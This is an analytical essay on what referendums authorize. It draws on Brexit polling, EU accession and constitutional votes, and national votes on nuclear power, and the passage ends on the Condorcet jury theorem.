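Most people in Britain now think the decision was a mistake. YouGov's *What do Britons think of Brexit, 10 years since the referendum?* found that 30% thought the country was right to vote to leave and 57% thought it was wrong. Support for rejoining depends on how pollsters ask. YouGov found 55% in favor and 33% against in April 2026. In More in Common's *10 years on* (2026), 48% said they would vote to rejoin in a second referendum and 28% said they would vote to stay out, with the rest not voting or unsure. Support was higher for a vaguer proposal, a closer relationship without rejoining the EU, the single market or the customs union. YouGov (2026) found 73% in favor of this and 15% against in late September 2026.

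Part of this shift happened without anyone changing their mind. Older people voted heavily for Leave and have since died in large numbers, while most of those who have reached voting age are against Brexit. Researchers can separate the two effects by dividing voters into groups by year of birth:

change in support = Σ (change in group's size × its average support) + Σ (group's average size × change in its support)

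The first sum is turnover, and the second is changing opinion within each group. *Will support for Brexit become extinct?* (Frese, Harkonen and Hix, 2022) used YouGov polls and attributed about 35% of the fall in support between 2016 and 2022 to turnover.

Kellner (2025), in *The UK and closer ties with the EU*, reached a similar figure by simple bookkeeping, in millions of voters.

| | Remain / rejoin | Leave / stay out |
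|---|---|---|
| Result in 2016 | 16.1 | 17.4 |
| Voters who have died | −1.8 | −3.2 |
| New voters | +2.5 | +0.5 |
| Remain voters who would now stay out | −1.1 | +1.1 |
| Leave voters who would now rejoin | +4.1 | −4.1 |
| Estimate for 2025 | 19.8 | 11.7 |

A Leave majority of 1.3 million becomes a rejoin majority of 8.1 million, a swing of 9.4 million. Deaths and new voters account for 3.4 million of it, or 36%, and changed minds for the other 6 million. The agreement with the earlier study is partly luck, since the two cover different years and questions. Kellner also assumes that 29% of surviving Leave voters would vote to rejoin. More in Common puts it at 18% of Leave voters, and with that figure changed minds account for so much less that deaths and new voters explain just over half the swing. With either figure, deaths and new voters alone would have erased Leave's original majority.

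Getting used to Brexit can't explain regret on this scale, but the regret doesn't have to mean that leaving was the worse option. Voters may be unhappy with whatever they have. Leonard points out that they turned against EU membership when it was the status quo in 2016, and have turned against Brexit now that it is the status quo. Had Remain won, many people might now be telling pollsters that Britain should have left. Alternatively, voters may regret how Britain left. According to Newswav's *Most Gen Z Britons want vote to rejoin the EU*, More in Common found that people tend to think Brexit could have worked well and that politicians ruined it. Some of those people presumably have in mind a form of Leave that was never on offer.

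Thinking that voters should never have had the choice is also different from disliking the result, and it matters more for authorization. This view has become more common. Ipsos (2026) found that the share of Labour voters who thought it right to hold the referendum had fallen from 59% in 2016 to 36%. Among Reform UK voters it was 70%, compared with 93% in 2016 among voters for UKIP, another party that Nigel Farage once led. However, King's College London's *The Brexit vote 10 years on* (2026) found that still fewer than half of the public think the referendum was a mistake.

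### Any form of leaving, or nothing definite

Many Leave supporters held that the vote authorized leaving in whatever form the government could get. There is a good case for this. People often authorize an act before they know the details, as when an owner tells an agent to sell a house before anyone has made an offer. The government had sent every household a leaflet promising to implement the result. Anyone who dreaded a hard exit more than they disliked the EU could have voted Remain. Both main parties then stood in the 2017 election on a promise to leave. Verfassungsblog concedes that if democracy is simply a set of rules under which the majority decides, the vote counts as a success however little people knew.

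However, an agent who sells the house for a tenth of its value can't defend himself by repeating the instruction to sell, and permission to leave in any form doesn't help a government choose a form. In the example of 100 voters, 40 of the 52 who voted Leave prefer a hard exit to a soft one, but 60 of all 100 prefer the soft one. A government that thinks the referendum let only the winning side decide how the country leaves will choose a hard exit, and one that thinks the losers still have a say will choose a soft one. A 52–48 result doesn't settle which government is right, but I see no reason why people who lose one vote should also lose their say in the next decision.

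The opposing view is that the vote authorized negotiation at most, and perhaps nothing definite. The referendum was advisory in law, and the Supreme Court ruled in the *Miller* case that ministers needed an act of Parliament to give notice. When Cameron resigned the morning after the vote, he left even the decision to start talks to the next prime minister. If most voters might have preferred staying to every real form of leaving, it seems wrong to say they authorized whichever one they got. Verfassungsblog adds that on more demanding theories of democracy, people who lack reliable information and a decent education can't fully take part in a decision.

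Taken strictly, this view would also discount every election and every vote on a principle, because ill-informed people vote in every election and a vote on a principle leaves the terms for later. Moreover, 17.4 million people voted to leave, and a government that negotiated for two years, disliked the terms and stayed in would have been treating their votes as an opinion poll. The referendum plausibly gave the government a right to seek an exit and put the burden of argument on anyone who wanted to stay. It didn't settle whether Britain's relationship with the EU should resemble Norway's or Canada's. That decision needed separate authority, whether from Parliament, a second referendum on finished terms or the election of December 2019, which the Conservatives won with 43.6% of the vote.

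Later regret doesn't cancel whatever authority there was. A homeowner who had a wall knocked down can't accuse the builder of trespassing because she now misses it. But Kellner has a point in complaining that people who call it undemocratic to overturn the 2016 result give the votes of the dead more weight than the views of the young. The permission to leave, which the government used on 31 January 2020, didn't include a promise to stay out.

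## How have votes on joining the EU and on new constitutions dealt with the unknown?

Britain voted to leave the EU in 2016 before negotiating the terms of its exit, but a country that wants to join usually agrees the terms with the EU before its voters say yes or no. Similarly, countries that replace their constitution often have a special assembly draft the text before the public votes on it. Voters can then read what they are voting on, though it is less clear whether they know what they are choosing. Some countries, however, have voted before the terms were agreed.

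| Vote | What voters had in front of them | Yes | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, 1972 | Agreed terms of membership | 46.5% | 79% |
| Norway, 1994 | Agreed terms of membership | 47.8% | 89% |
| Malta, 2003 | Agreed terms of membership | 53.7% | 91% |
| Estonia, 2003 | Agreed terms of membership | 66.8% | 64% |
| Croatia, 2012 | Agreed terms of membership | 66.7% | 44% |
| Moldova, 2024 | Constitutional amendments, but no terms of membership | 50.4% | 51% |
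| Iceland, 2026 | A proposal to resume talks | 47.2% | 83% |

### Terms to read and neighbors to ask

A candidate country has to accept existing EU law, apart from any exceptions and delays its negotiators win. Malta, for example, got a 25-mile zone around its coast with strict limits on large fishing boats. Nine countries held referendums on joining in 2003, after the talks ended in December 2002, so voters could find out about such concessions before they voted.

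Voters could also ask people who already lived in the EU, just as Paul's critics advise would-be parents to ask people who have children. The EU had fifteen members, and Estonians could ask the Finns, who had joined in 1995. The comparison was imperfect, because no member state had ever been part of the Soviet Union. But Greece, Spain and Portugal had joined within about a decade of leaving dictatorship behind, which gave voters some basis for comparison.

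Most of the nine votes produced large majorities. Malta's was the closest, and its Labour Party kept opposing membership until it lost a general election the following month. Croatia voted in January 2012, six weeks after signing its treaty. About two thirds voted yes, but turnout was so low that they made up only 29% of registered voters. Croatians had an advantage over the voters of 2003 because they could see the EU struggling through a debt crisis before deciding whether they still wanted to join.

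### What the treaty left out

More than 90% of those who voted in Slovakia's 2003 referendum voted to join the EU. The accession treaty committed the country to adopting the euro eventually, which it did in 2009. Two years later, the other euro countries asked it to guarantee billions of euros for a larger rescue fund, partly to help countries richer than itself. The governing coalition split over the request and the government fell. In 2015, EU governments voted to share out asylum seekers among member states, over the objections of Slovakia, Hungary, Romania and the Czech Republic.

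Neither decision was in the treaty of 2003. A defender of the vote can reply that the treaty did set out who would make such decisions and how. Ministers would settle many questions by majority vote, while changes to the treaties would need every member's agreement. On this view, Slovaks knowingly accepted a method of making decisions under which their country could be outvoted, as it was on asylum.

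That answer is fair for asylum but weaker for the rescue fund, which governments set up by a separate agreement. The treaties barred member states from taking on one another's debts, so a Slovak who had read them carefully might have been more surprised by the fund than one who hadn't.

Voters also couldn't tell from the treaty how many of their fellow citizens would use their new rights to move abroad, or how much their own villages would empty as a result. Lithuanians gained the right to work in other member states, at first only in those that chose to open their job markets. The country's population fell from about 3.4 million in 2004 to 2.8 million fifteen years later, largely because of emigration. People had been leaving before 2004 too, so EU membership doesn't explain all of the decline.

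A vote on an accession treaty or a constitution is a vote on both a finished text and a process, because much of the text gives institutions the power to make decisions later.

### Norway refuses twice

Norwegians have voted twice on agreed terms of membership and rejected them both times, with 53.5% voting no in 1972 and 52.2% in 1994. By the second vote, they had seen two decades of Danish membership. The government held that vote after Finland and Sweden had both voted yes, which put as much pressure as possible on Norwegians to follow.

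*The 1994 EU Referendum in Norway* (Pettersen, Jenssen and Listhaug, 1996) reports that between Norway's 1972 and 1994 referendums, the share of people working in farming, fishing and similar jobs fell from 12% to 6%, and the number with a university degree rose considerably. These changes should have helped the Yes side. Yet the correlation between municipalities' No votes in 1972 and 1994 was 0.88, where 1 would mean an identical pattern. In 1994, population density and closeness to a city explained 61% of the variation in the vote between municipalities.

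This doesn't prove that individuals kept their opinions, since many of the voters of 1972 had died. But if opposition had come mostly from not knowing what membership would be like, 22 years of watching neighboring countries should have changed the pattern more. It seems more likely that people in remote areas had lasting reasons to vote no, such as keeping control of fishing grounds and protecting small farms. People can have good reasons to reject a transformative choice without being able to picture it, just as citizens of an autocracy can have good reasons to choose democracy.

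Voting no did not keep Norway as it was, either. In 1994 it entered the single market through the European Economic Area, and it has to adopt the market's rules without having a vote on them. Iceland, in the same position, has adopted some 9,000 EU legal acts. Norwegians who voted no therefore also accepted future rules they could not foresee, and they have less say over those rules than EU members do.

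### How reversible is membership?

Voters can take a bigger risk if they can undo it later. The EU treaties had no exit clause until 2009, so in 2003 the best evidence that a place could leave was Greenland. It had entered the European Community, the EU's predecessor, in 1973 as part of Denmark, although about 70% of Greenland's voters were against joining. After gaining home rule, Greenland held a referendum in 1982, and about 53% voted to leave. The member states amended the treaties to release it, and it left in 1985.

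So membership was legally reversible even without an exit clause, but leaving took three years for a territory of about 50,000 people that depended mainly on fishing. Greenland didn't fully regain its old position, because European boats kept fishing in its waters in return for payments and tariff-free access for Greenland's catch. Its case was also unusually easy, because it had never been a member state in its own right and its people remained citizens of Denmark, which stayed in.

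Greenlanders' opposition to membership fell from 70% to 53% after nine years inside, and they may have been getting used to it. Changes in the electorate may also explain part of the fall, as may the difference between voting to join and voting to leave. But if experience was softening opinion, a vote held ten years later might have favoured staying. Reversing a choice becomes harder politically as people adapt to it, even when it remains legally possible.

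### Voting before the terms exist

Iceland held a vote on whether to negotiate with the EU before any vote on joining. It had applied in 2009, but the talks ended in 2013 when a Eurosceptic government took over. By then the two sides had finished 11 of the 33 policy chapters, but Iceland had not yet adopted a formal position on fisheries, the hardest one. On 29 August 2026 voters answered the question "Should Iceland resume accession negotiations with the European Union?" The government promised a second referendum on joining if the talks succeeded (Government of Iceland, *Government proposes referendum on whether to return to EU accession talks*, 2026). Prime Minister Kristrún Frostadóttir called the first vote a request for "a mandate to negotiate" (Bertuzzi and Jones, *Iceland's moment of reckoning*, 2026).

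Icelandic voters rejected further EU accession talks by 52.8% to 47.2%. Xinhua's *Icelandic gov't not to pursue further EU accession talks* (2026) quotes the prime minister's promise that there would be none during the government's term.

A yes vote would have authorized a process without committing voters to its result, much as hiring an architect to draw up plans doesn't authorize construction. A process needs less permission because people can still reject what it produces, and a simple calculation shows how much that matters. Suppose a voter thinks that talks have a probability *q* of producing terms she would accept. She gains *g* from joining on good terms, loses *b* from joining on bad terms, and loses *c* from holding the talks.

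value of talks with a second vote = qg − c

value of talks without a second vote = qg − (1 − q)b − c

If *q* is 0.4, *g* and *b* are both 10 and *c* is 1, the talks are worth +3 with a second vote and −3 without one, so the same person should vote yes if there will be a second vote and no if there won't. This may be why the pre-referendum polls summarized in *Iceland's EU Referendum* (Arnórsson) found more support for talks than for membership.

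This calculation assumes that other voters would also reject bad terms. Someone who opposes membership on any terms has nothing to gain from talks and might be outvoted at the end of them. Bertuzzi and Jones observe that a No meant refusing even to find out what the deal would be. That refusal made sense for people who already knew they would not accept sharing control of Iceland's fishing grounds. Ha and Melley (2026), in *Icelandic voters reject a proposal to restart negotiations*, describe the fishing industry as the leading opponent and note that Iceland already had access to the single market.

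Another objection is that talks reveal little. Former prime minister Sigmundur Davíð Gunnlaugsson, cited by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, compares joining the EU to a job interview and says only Icelanders mistake it for a negotiation. If that were right, the terms would be known in advance and the first referendum would really be about membership. He is right that candidates must accept most EU law as it stands. But Malta's fishing zone shows that some exceptions are possible, and Icelanders cared most about fish.

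Even successful talks would have told voters only which terms they were getting, not how *g* and *b* would look from inside the EU.

Moldova also voted before the terms existed, but its vote had a greater effect. In October 2024, four months after accession talks began, voters decided whether to amend the constitution so that the country could join. Nigai's *Moldova's Constitutional Court validates EU integration referendum* reports that the amendments declare the country's European path irreversible and let parliament approve accession by an ordinary "organic law". According to *Republic of Moldova Presidential Election and Constitutional Referendum* (2025), by ODIHR, the election observers of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, parliament can now remove conflicts between the constitution and EU law with 51 of its 101 members, instead of the two-thirds majority of 67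 it would otherwise have needed.

Interfax-Ukraine's *Moldova's Constitutional Court upholds results of referendum on European integration* reports 749,719 Yes votes and 739,155 No votes, a margin of 10,564. The outcome depended on whether invalid ballots counted toward the total. The electoral code requires a majority of those who took part. Including those who cast invalid ballots, 1,531,392 people took part, and 49.0% of them voted Yes. The Constitutional Court decided that only valid votes mattered. It had already ruled that the amendments did not affect sovereignty, so they did not need a majority of all registered voters.

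*Anchoring European Integration in Moldova's Constitution* (Secrieru, 2024) reports that opposition members of Moldova's parliament had argued that a referendum would make sense only once the terms of membership were clear. The case for voting early was that Moldova had swung between pro-European and pro-Russian governments since independence, stalling its reforms each time. A country that keeps changing direction may never complete years of negotiations, so a commitment has some value even before anyone knows the terms.

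This is a good reason to authorize talks and reforms, but it doesn't justify treating the vote as permission to join on whatever terms emerge. Voters had a finished text, but it set out how to decide on joining and doesn't guarantee them another referendum. ODIHR also criticized the ballot for combining a general question about joining with specific amendments, which the Venice Commission advises against. Someone who wanted to join but keep the two-thirds rule couldn't vote for both. The governing party won 55 seats in 2025, enough to approve accession under the new rule but not under the old one.

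Voters can declare a commitment irreversible in a constitution, but that does not make it irreversible. Secrieru notes that Georgia adopted a similar commitment in 2018, and in November 2024 its government put off EU accession talks until 2028.

### Chile approves the idea and rejects two drafts

Chile most clearly separated the vote on starting the process from the vote on its result. After huge protests in 2019, politicians agreed to ask voters whether to replace the 1980 constitution, which dated from Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship. In October 2020, 78% said yes. An elected convention of 155 members, in which the left was strong, wrote a draft of 388 articles, but 62% of voters rejected it in September 2022. A new council dominated by the right then produced a second draft, which 56% rejected in December 2023.

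Part of the reversal came from a change in who voted. Voting was voluntary in 2020, when turnout was 51%, and compulsory in 2022, when it was 86%. But this can't explain all of it, because about 5.9 million people voted for a new constitution in 2020 and only about 4.9 million voted for the draft in 2022, although 5.5 million more people took part. Apart from those who had died or stayed at home, at least a million people must have wanted a new constitution but not that draft.

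As with the forms of Brexit, a majority can want change even when no particular change has majority support. Chileans could reject the draft while still wanting a new constitution because the rules required a vote on the text and kept the old constitution in force if they refused. The first vote had authorized the convention only to write a draft.

Requiring approval at both stages provides this protection, but it also favors whatever is already in place, so a country can be left with a constitution its voters wanted to replace. Chileans still live under a constitution that 78% of voters had asked to replace, though parliament has amended it many times. The 2023 vote was hardly an endorsement of it, since many on the left kept it only because they thought the new draft was worse. Iceland's process stopped in parliament, which had still not enacted a draft constitution nine years after voters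 backed it in a non-binding referendum in 2012.

A finished text can also leave much undecided. Chile's first draft declared the country a "plurinational" state and recognized Indigenous justice systems, but it left later laws to settle how these would work alongside the ordinary courts, so voters could not tell from the text which system would handle which disputes. They could look at Bolivia and Ecuador, which had adopted plurinational constitutions more than a decade earlier, but Bolivia has a much larger Indigenous population and both countries' politics differ from Chile's.

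When the text of a treaty or constitution is finished before the vote, voters can know its terms. They can also learn who will make later decisions and by what majority, but not what those decisions will be. Nor can they learn from the text what living under the new rules will be like. Estonians learned more about that from the Finns, who had already joined the EU, than from the treaty, but a country that goes first has no such example to learn from.

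## Did votes on nuclear power settle the question?

Several countries have held referendums on nuclear power, which few voters understand in detail and whose waste stays dangerous for about 100,000 years. These votes are the closest precedent for a referendum on a powerful new technology, and most of them did not settle the question.

| Vote | Question | Result | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
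| Austria, 1978 | Open a finished plant? | 50.5% no | The plant never opened |
| Sweden, 1980 | Which of three phase-outs? | 39.1% for the most popular | Parliament set a 2010 deadline, then dropped it |
| Italy, 1987 | Repeal three laws that helped nuclear power? | 72–81% yes | All plants had closed by 1990 |
| Italy, 2011 | Repeal the law allowing new plants? | 94% yes | Parliament reopened the way to new plants in 2026 |
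| Switzerland, 2017 | Accept an energy law that bans new plants? | 58.2% yes | A vote on lifting the ban is due in February 2027 |
| Taiwan, 2018 | Repeal the legal deadline for a phase-out? | 59.5% yes | The last reactor closed in 2025 anyway |
| Kazakhstan, 2024 | Build a plant? | 71.1% yes | The government chose a Russian supplier |
| Taiwan, 2025 | Restart a plant if regulators find it safe? | 74.2% yes, but too few votes | The owner applied to restart it anyway |
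| Taiwan, 2026 | Abolish the "nuclear-free homeland" policy? | 62.0% yes | No plant reopens automatically |

Nuclear power is only partly a transformative choice. A kitchen light works the same way whatever generates the electricity, so reactors probably changed few people's values. The referendum campaigns may have changed more people's values. Sweden's Green Party grew out of the losing side of the 1980 nuclear referendum, much as the Leaver and Remainer identities grew out of the Brexit vote.

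### Austria leaves a finished plant unopened

Austria's parliament had unanimously ordered a nuclear plant at Zwentendorf, and by 1978 it was ready to start. In a referendum that year, voters rejected the law that would have permitted nuclear power and allowed the plant to open, by 1,606,777 votes to 1,576,709. If 15,035 No voters, fewer than one in 100, had voted Yes instead, the plant would have opened.

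Some of those No votes may have had little to do with nuclear power. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had hinted at resigning if the law failed, which gave opposition supporters a reason to vote against a plant many of them wanted. Kreisky stayed in office and won a bigger majority the following year.

Even so, this result has lasted longer than any other in the table. Parliament banned nuclear power within six weeks. Some politicians kept trying to lift the ban, but their efforts faded after a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, in April 1986. In 1999 parliament wrote the ban into the constitution. The decision lasted despite the narrow margin because the government obeyed it at once and later events helped the winners.

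The ballot paper did not specify what would replace the plant. A coal-fired power station at nearby Dürnrohr partly replaced it and burned coal until 2019.

### Sweden's three ways to phase out

Sweden's parties agreed to hold an advisory referendum after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A year later, voters chose among three options. Options 1 and 2 would let the number of reactors grow from six to twelve and then phase them out as the need for electricity allowed. Option 2 shared most of its wording with Option 1 but added public ownership of future plants. Option 3 would stop the expansion and close the six working reactors within ten years.

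Option 1 got 18.9%, Option 2 got 39.1% and Option 3 got 38.7%, while 3.3% of voters left their ballots blank. The same votes support quite different conclusions:

| Reading of the result | Options counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Swedes wanted more reactors first | 1 and 2 | 58.0% |
| Swedes wanted nuclear power to end eventually | 1, 2 and 3 | 96.7% |
| Swedes wanted it to end within ten years | 3 | 38.7% |

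The vote for a phase-out reached 96.7% because every option on the ballot included one. Swedes who wanted to keep nuclear power for good could only leave the ballot blank or pick one of the slower options and hope the phase-out never came. Option 2 was still probably the right winner, because it was the natural second choice for supporters of both other options and so would likely have beaten either one in a head-to-head vote. But it was hard to work out what Option 2 committed the country to.

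Sweden's parliament decided that the referendum result meant closing every reactor by 2010, a date that had not been on the ballot. Sweden then finished building all twelve reactors, closed two of them for political reasons in 1999 and 2005, and abandoned the deadline. A 2009 agreement let companies replace old reactors with new ones. Owners shut four more, mainly because the reactors were losing money, and the remaining six produce about 30% of the country's electricity.

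The Swedish state is now helping to build more reactors. World Nuclear News' *Swedish state taking majority stake in Videberg Kraft* (2026) reports that it will take 60% of a company planning three small reactors near the existing Ringhals plant. Cunnane's *New Swedish government to maintain nuclear focus* (2026) reports that the four parties forming the next government have agreed to keep the policy.

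Sweden has not held a second referendum on nuclear power. Every party in parliament had promised to follow the result of the first, in 1980, so opponents of new reactors have some grounds for complaint. But the youngest people who voted then are now about 64, and the parties behind the new policy campaigned for it openly in 2022. An election is an imprecise mandate for reactors because it covers many other issues, but the 1980 ballot was ambiguous and is now 46 years old, so it is hardly a better reason to forbid them.

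### Voting after an accident

In the months after the Chernobyl explosion, Italian campaigners gathered signatures for a referendum on nuclear power, which took place in November 1987. Because this kind of Italian referendum can only repeal laws, voters could not directly decide whether to close the country's plants. They instead ended a national committee's power to choose sites when regions failed to, payments to towns that hosted nuclear or coal plants, and the state electricity company's permission to join nuclear projects abroad. None of these repeals closed a plant, but governments took them as a general rejection of nuclear power.

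Fukushima probably affected the second Italian vote mostly by raising turnout. Silvio Berlusconi's government had planned as many as ten new reactors, and opponents had already secured a referendum against them when a tsunami wrecked the Japanese plant in March 2011. An Italian repeal counts only if at least half of registered voters take part, and no referendum had reached that threshold since 1995. In June 2011, about 57% took part. The same ballot also had questions on water privatization and on a law that let Berlusconi avoid attending trials, so Fukushima doesn't fully explain the turnout. The 94% vote for repeal also overstates opposition to nuclear power, since supporters could help defeat the repeal by staying at home.

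Berlusconi had tried to avoid the vote by withdrawing the plans, and admitted that he wanted to let public opinion calm down for a year or two. It is fair to ask whether people can judge a technology well three months after a disaster, even if his tactic sounds cynical.

An accident is evidence, so voters should take some notice of it. Suppose a voter thinks it equally likely that serious accidents happen once in 2,000 reactor-years or once in 20,000, where a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year. With 400 reactors in the world, the chance of at least one serious accident in a given year is about 18% on the first view and 2% on the second. If an accident happens, her odds become

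P(high risk | accident) ÷ P(low risk | accident) ≈ 0.18 ÷ 0.02 = 9

and she should now be 90% sure that the risk is high. Each quiet year afterwards multiplies the odds by about 0.84, so it takes some twelve quiet years to bring her back to even. A voter who has forgotten the accident after two years is making a mistake, and so is one who ignores thirty quiet years.

Voters can learn only so much from an accident, because reactors differ. Chernobyl's design had flaws that Italy's plants did not share, and an accident caused by a tsunami is little guide to the risks of a reactor far from the sea. Voters also have to weigh the harm from whatever energy source would replace nuclear power, and that harm rarely gets the same news coverage.

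The Swiss have voted on nuclear power often enough to give a rough idea of how opinion moves. In 1984, 45.0% backed a ban on further plants. In 1990, four years after Chernobyl, 54.5% backed a ten-year halt to new ones. In 2003, only 41.6% voted to extend it. Chernobyl seems to have increased opposition for a time, though the proposals differed, and a ten-year halt is easier to support than a permanent ban.

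In 1990, Swiss voters approved a temporary halt to new nuclear plants and rejected a complete phase-out on the same day. This seems a sensible response to the frightening news from Chernobyl, since the halt would expire unless voters renewed it. Italy's 1987 vote had no time limit, and the Italian government closed working plants that would be expensive to replace.

Governments can also change nuclear policy abruptly without a referendum, as Germany's did. Angela Merkel's government extended the lives of the country's reactors in 2010, then ordered the oldest ones offline within days of the Fukushima accident and later set a date for closing the rest.

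### Second thoughts in Switzerland and Italy

The Swiss ban on new nuclear plants dates from 2017, when 58.2% of voters accepted a law that also promoted renewable energy and energy saving. Some of them may have wanted the subsidies more than the ban. Existing plants could keep running as long as they were safe, and six months earlier voters had rejected a fixed limit on their lifetimes.

Swissinfo's *Swiss parliament reopens door to nuclear power* (2026) reports that parliament voted in June 2026 to allow new plants again. Opponents then submitted more than 131,800 signatures to force a referendum, according to Le News' *Swiss parties submit referendum to preserve ban on new nuclear power plants* (2026). Swissinfo's *Switzerland to vote on nuclear power, foie gras and naturalisation* gives the date as 28 February 2027. The Greens, the Social Democrats and the Liberal Greens want to keep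 the ban, while the Swiss People's Party and the Radical-Liberals want to lift it. Voters will confirm or reverse the decision they made in 2017.

Italy is changing course through parliament. On 23 September 2026 the Senate gave final approval to a law on "sustainable" nuclear power by 81 votes to 51, with 7 abstentions. Pagella Politica's *Che cosa prevede la nuova legge sul nucleare approvata al Senato* (2026) explains that the law doesn't authorize any plants or choose any sites, but gives the government twelve months to write the detailed rules.

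Whether Italy's parliament may bring back nuclear power after two referendums depends on how long a repeal binds it. In 2012 the Constitutional Court struck down a law that restored rules on local services that voters had repealed the year before. It held that parliament could not restore them unless the political situation or the facts had changed. They have plausibly changed for nuclear power, given the fifteen years, several elections and new reactor designs since the last referendum. But voters rejected it in both 1987 and 2011, so another referendum would be the safer source of permission.

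### Taiwan votes four times

According to Global Taiwan Institute's *From “Nuclear-Free Homeland” to Pragmatic Pivot* (2026), Taiwan's Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) has opposed nuclear power since its founding in 1986, while governments of its rival, the Kuomintang (KMT), built all three of the island's working plants. The DPP won the 2016 election promising a nuclear-free Taiwan by 2025 and put the deadline into law. In 2018 voters repealed the deadline, but the government still refused to extend the life of any plant. Its economics minister cited "strong public objection", although 59.5% had voted for repeal two months earlier.

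The government could point out that the wording only repealed a deadline and didn't oblige anyone to keep reactors running. A vote on such a narrow legal question may therefore do little to constrain a government that disagrees with the voters. Three years later, 52.8% voted against resuming construction of a fourth plant.

In August 2025, three months after the last reactor closed, voters considered whether to restart its plant, Maanshan, if regulators found no safety problem. Yes won by 4,341,432 votes to 1,511,693, but the referendum failed because Yes votes also had to reach a quarter of the electorate, about 5 million. The state power company, Taipower, still submitted a restart plan the following March, and World Nuclear News' *Taiwan regulator completes review of restart plan* (2026) reports that the regulator had finished reviewing it by late September. By then the KMT was demanding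 that the president apologize for the phase-out, according to Taipei Times' *KMT calls for DPP apology over nuclear power U-turn* (2026). Work on reopening a reactor thus continued despite the failed vote, just as the reactors had closed despite the successful vote in 2018.

A fourth vote followed on 28 November 2026. World Nuclear News' *Taiwan votes in favour of return to nuclear energy* (2026) gives preliminary results of 7,434,677 votes for abolishing the nuclear-free policy and 4,557,768 against. The Yes share was lower than in 2025, but this time the Yes vote easily passed the threshold. Turnout more than doubled, from 29.5% to 62.8%, partly because a change in the law let the referendum be held on the same day as local elections (Joule Post, *Taiwan Nuclear Referendum 2026 Gives 7.43 Million Yes Votes*, 2026). The choice of date may have affected the outcome more than any change of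 opinion did.

The 2026 question was also less precise than the 2025 one, which named a plant and set a condition. It asked whether people supported using nuclear power "to revitalise the economy" as a means of abolishing the policy. The political scientist Wei-hao Huang told the Associated Press that the issue had hardly come up in the campaign and that the KMT wanted it on the ballot to bring out its own voters (republished by ABC News as *Taiwan votes to end 'nuclear-free homeland' policy*, 2026).

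The cabinet has promised to respect the result but insists on safety, a solution for nuclear waste and social consensus before any restart. The last condition is vague enough to block almost any restart. *743萬票同意 廢除非核家園公投通過* (陳, 2026) reports that for two years the government may not reverse the policy voters approved, and that anti-nuclear groups deny that the vote authorizes it to ignore costs and risks. The groups are right about this, since the referendum question didn't mention any plant, price or waste site.

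Kazakhstan's question in October 2024 was similarly open, asking only whether people agreed with building a nuclear plant. Turnout was 63.7%, and 71.1% of voters said yes. The following June, without a vote on the supplier, the government chose Russia's Rosatom to lead the work, a decision that could tie the country to Russian technology for decades. Police had also detained some opponents of the plant before the referendum, so the result is a poor measure of what Kazakhs would have chosen after an open debate.

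### France builds without asking

Prime Minister Pierre Messmer announced a large expansion of nuclear power in France in March 1974, after a sharp rise in oil prices. Neither voters nor parliament had approved it. During the 1981 presidential campaign, François Mitterrand promised to limit the program to plants already under construction until a properly informed public could vote in a referendum. Mitterrand won and canceled a disputed plant at Plogoff in Brittany, but he never held the referendum. France ended up with more than 50 reactors, which produce about two thirds of its electricity.

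French citizens were consulted less than Swedes or Italians, but they had the same duty to obey the planning laws and pay their electricity bills, if that duty comes from the authority of an elected government. In practice, the reactors constrained them more than any ballot could have, because by 1981 dozens were running or under construction, and a No vote would have meant abandoning an enormous investment.

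Defenders of the French approach can point to decades of low-carbon electricity and to polls in which most French people support nuclear power. But most Austrians oppose it, so both publics may just have got used to what they have. Good results also don't show that the French government had any permission at the start beyond a general mandate to govern.

Still, a referendum would not necessarily have given the French much more control. Swedes had one, but politicians chose the deadline for phasing out nuclear power, missed it and then abandoned it.

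### What later voters could undo

Bans are the easiest part to reverse. Sweden and Italy changed course through parliament, and the Swiss may do so with one vote. Permits take longer because regulators have to review the design and the site. A closed plant can sometimes reopen if its owner acts quickly, and Taiwan's Maanshan plant could be running again within about two years. Austria's Zwentendorf plant can't reopen because its owners have removed many of its parts.

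Lithuania's voters had less freedom because their country's EU accession treaty required it to close the Ignalina nuclear plant. In a 2008 referendum, 91.4% voted to keep it running longer, but turnout fell just short of the required half. Even a valid result could not have changed a treaty that other countries had signed, and the plant closed at the end of 2009.

Countries can also lose the skills to build reactors, though referendums are not the only cause. A Swedish company designed most of Sweden's reactors, but the country now plans to buy new ones from Britain's Rolls-Royce. France never voted to stop, but it also lost practice when it stopped ordering plants. Its newest reactor, at Flamanville in Normandy, took 17 years to build.

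Spent fuel is the hardest effect of nuclear power to undo. Later voters can decide where to bury it but can't choose not to have it. This gives some reason to be more careful about starting nuclear power than about postponing it. Austria's unopened plant left no spent fuel, and for some years a later majority could still have started it up. But refusing also had lasting effects, because the carbon dioxide from coal burned at Dürnrohr will stay in the air for centuries.

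Governments can also make a decision expensive to reverse. Regeringskansliet's *Utredning föreslår ny ersättning för kärnkraft som avvecklas* (2026) reports that a Swedish inquiry has proposed compensation for nuclear plants that close because of political decisions. Investors have good reason to want this after the last 46 years. Later voters could still close the plants, but they would have to pay the owners.

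## Can voters judge a technical question that has no precedent?

Austrians who voted on the Zwentendorf nuclear plant in 1978 had to weigh the risk of an accident against the drawbacks of other ways to make electricity, and few of them were engineers. The best-known argument for asking them anyway rests on the Condorcet jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. It states that if each person in a large group is only slightly more likely than not to pick the right option, the majority will, under certain conditions, almost always pick it. If the theorem applied to referendums, a majority vote would be strong evidence about which option is better, even if each voter knew little.

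### How a majority can know more than its members

The theorem assumes that there are two options and that one of them is correct. Each voter picks the correct one with the same probability *p*, known as voter competence, which is above one half. The votes are also independent, so one voter's mistake doesn't make anyone else's more likely. For an odd number of voters *n*, the probability of a correct majority is

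P = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from (n + 1)/2 to n

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* voters out of *n*. Each term is the probability that exactly *k* voters are right, and the sum covers every *k* large enough for a majority. With three voters and a *p* of 0.55, the sum is 3 × 0.55² × 0.45 + 0.55³, or about 57%. Larger groups do much better, as long as *p* is above one half.

| Number of voters | Majority correct if p = 0.55 | Majority correct if p = 0.45 |
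|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 3 | 57% | 43% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% |
| 1,001 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

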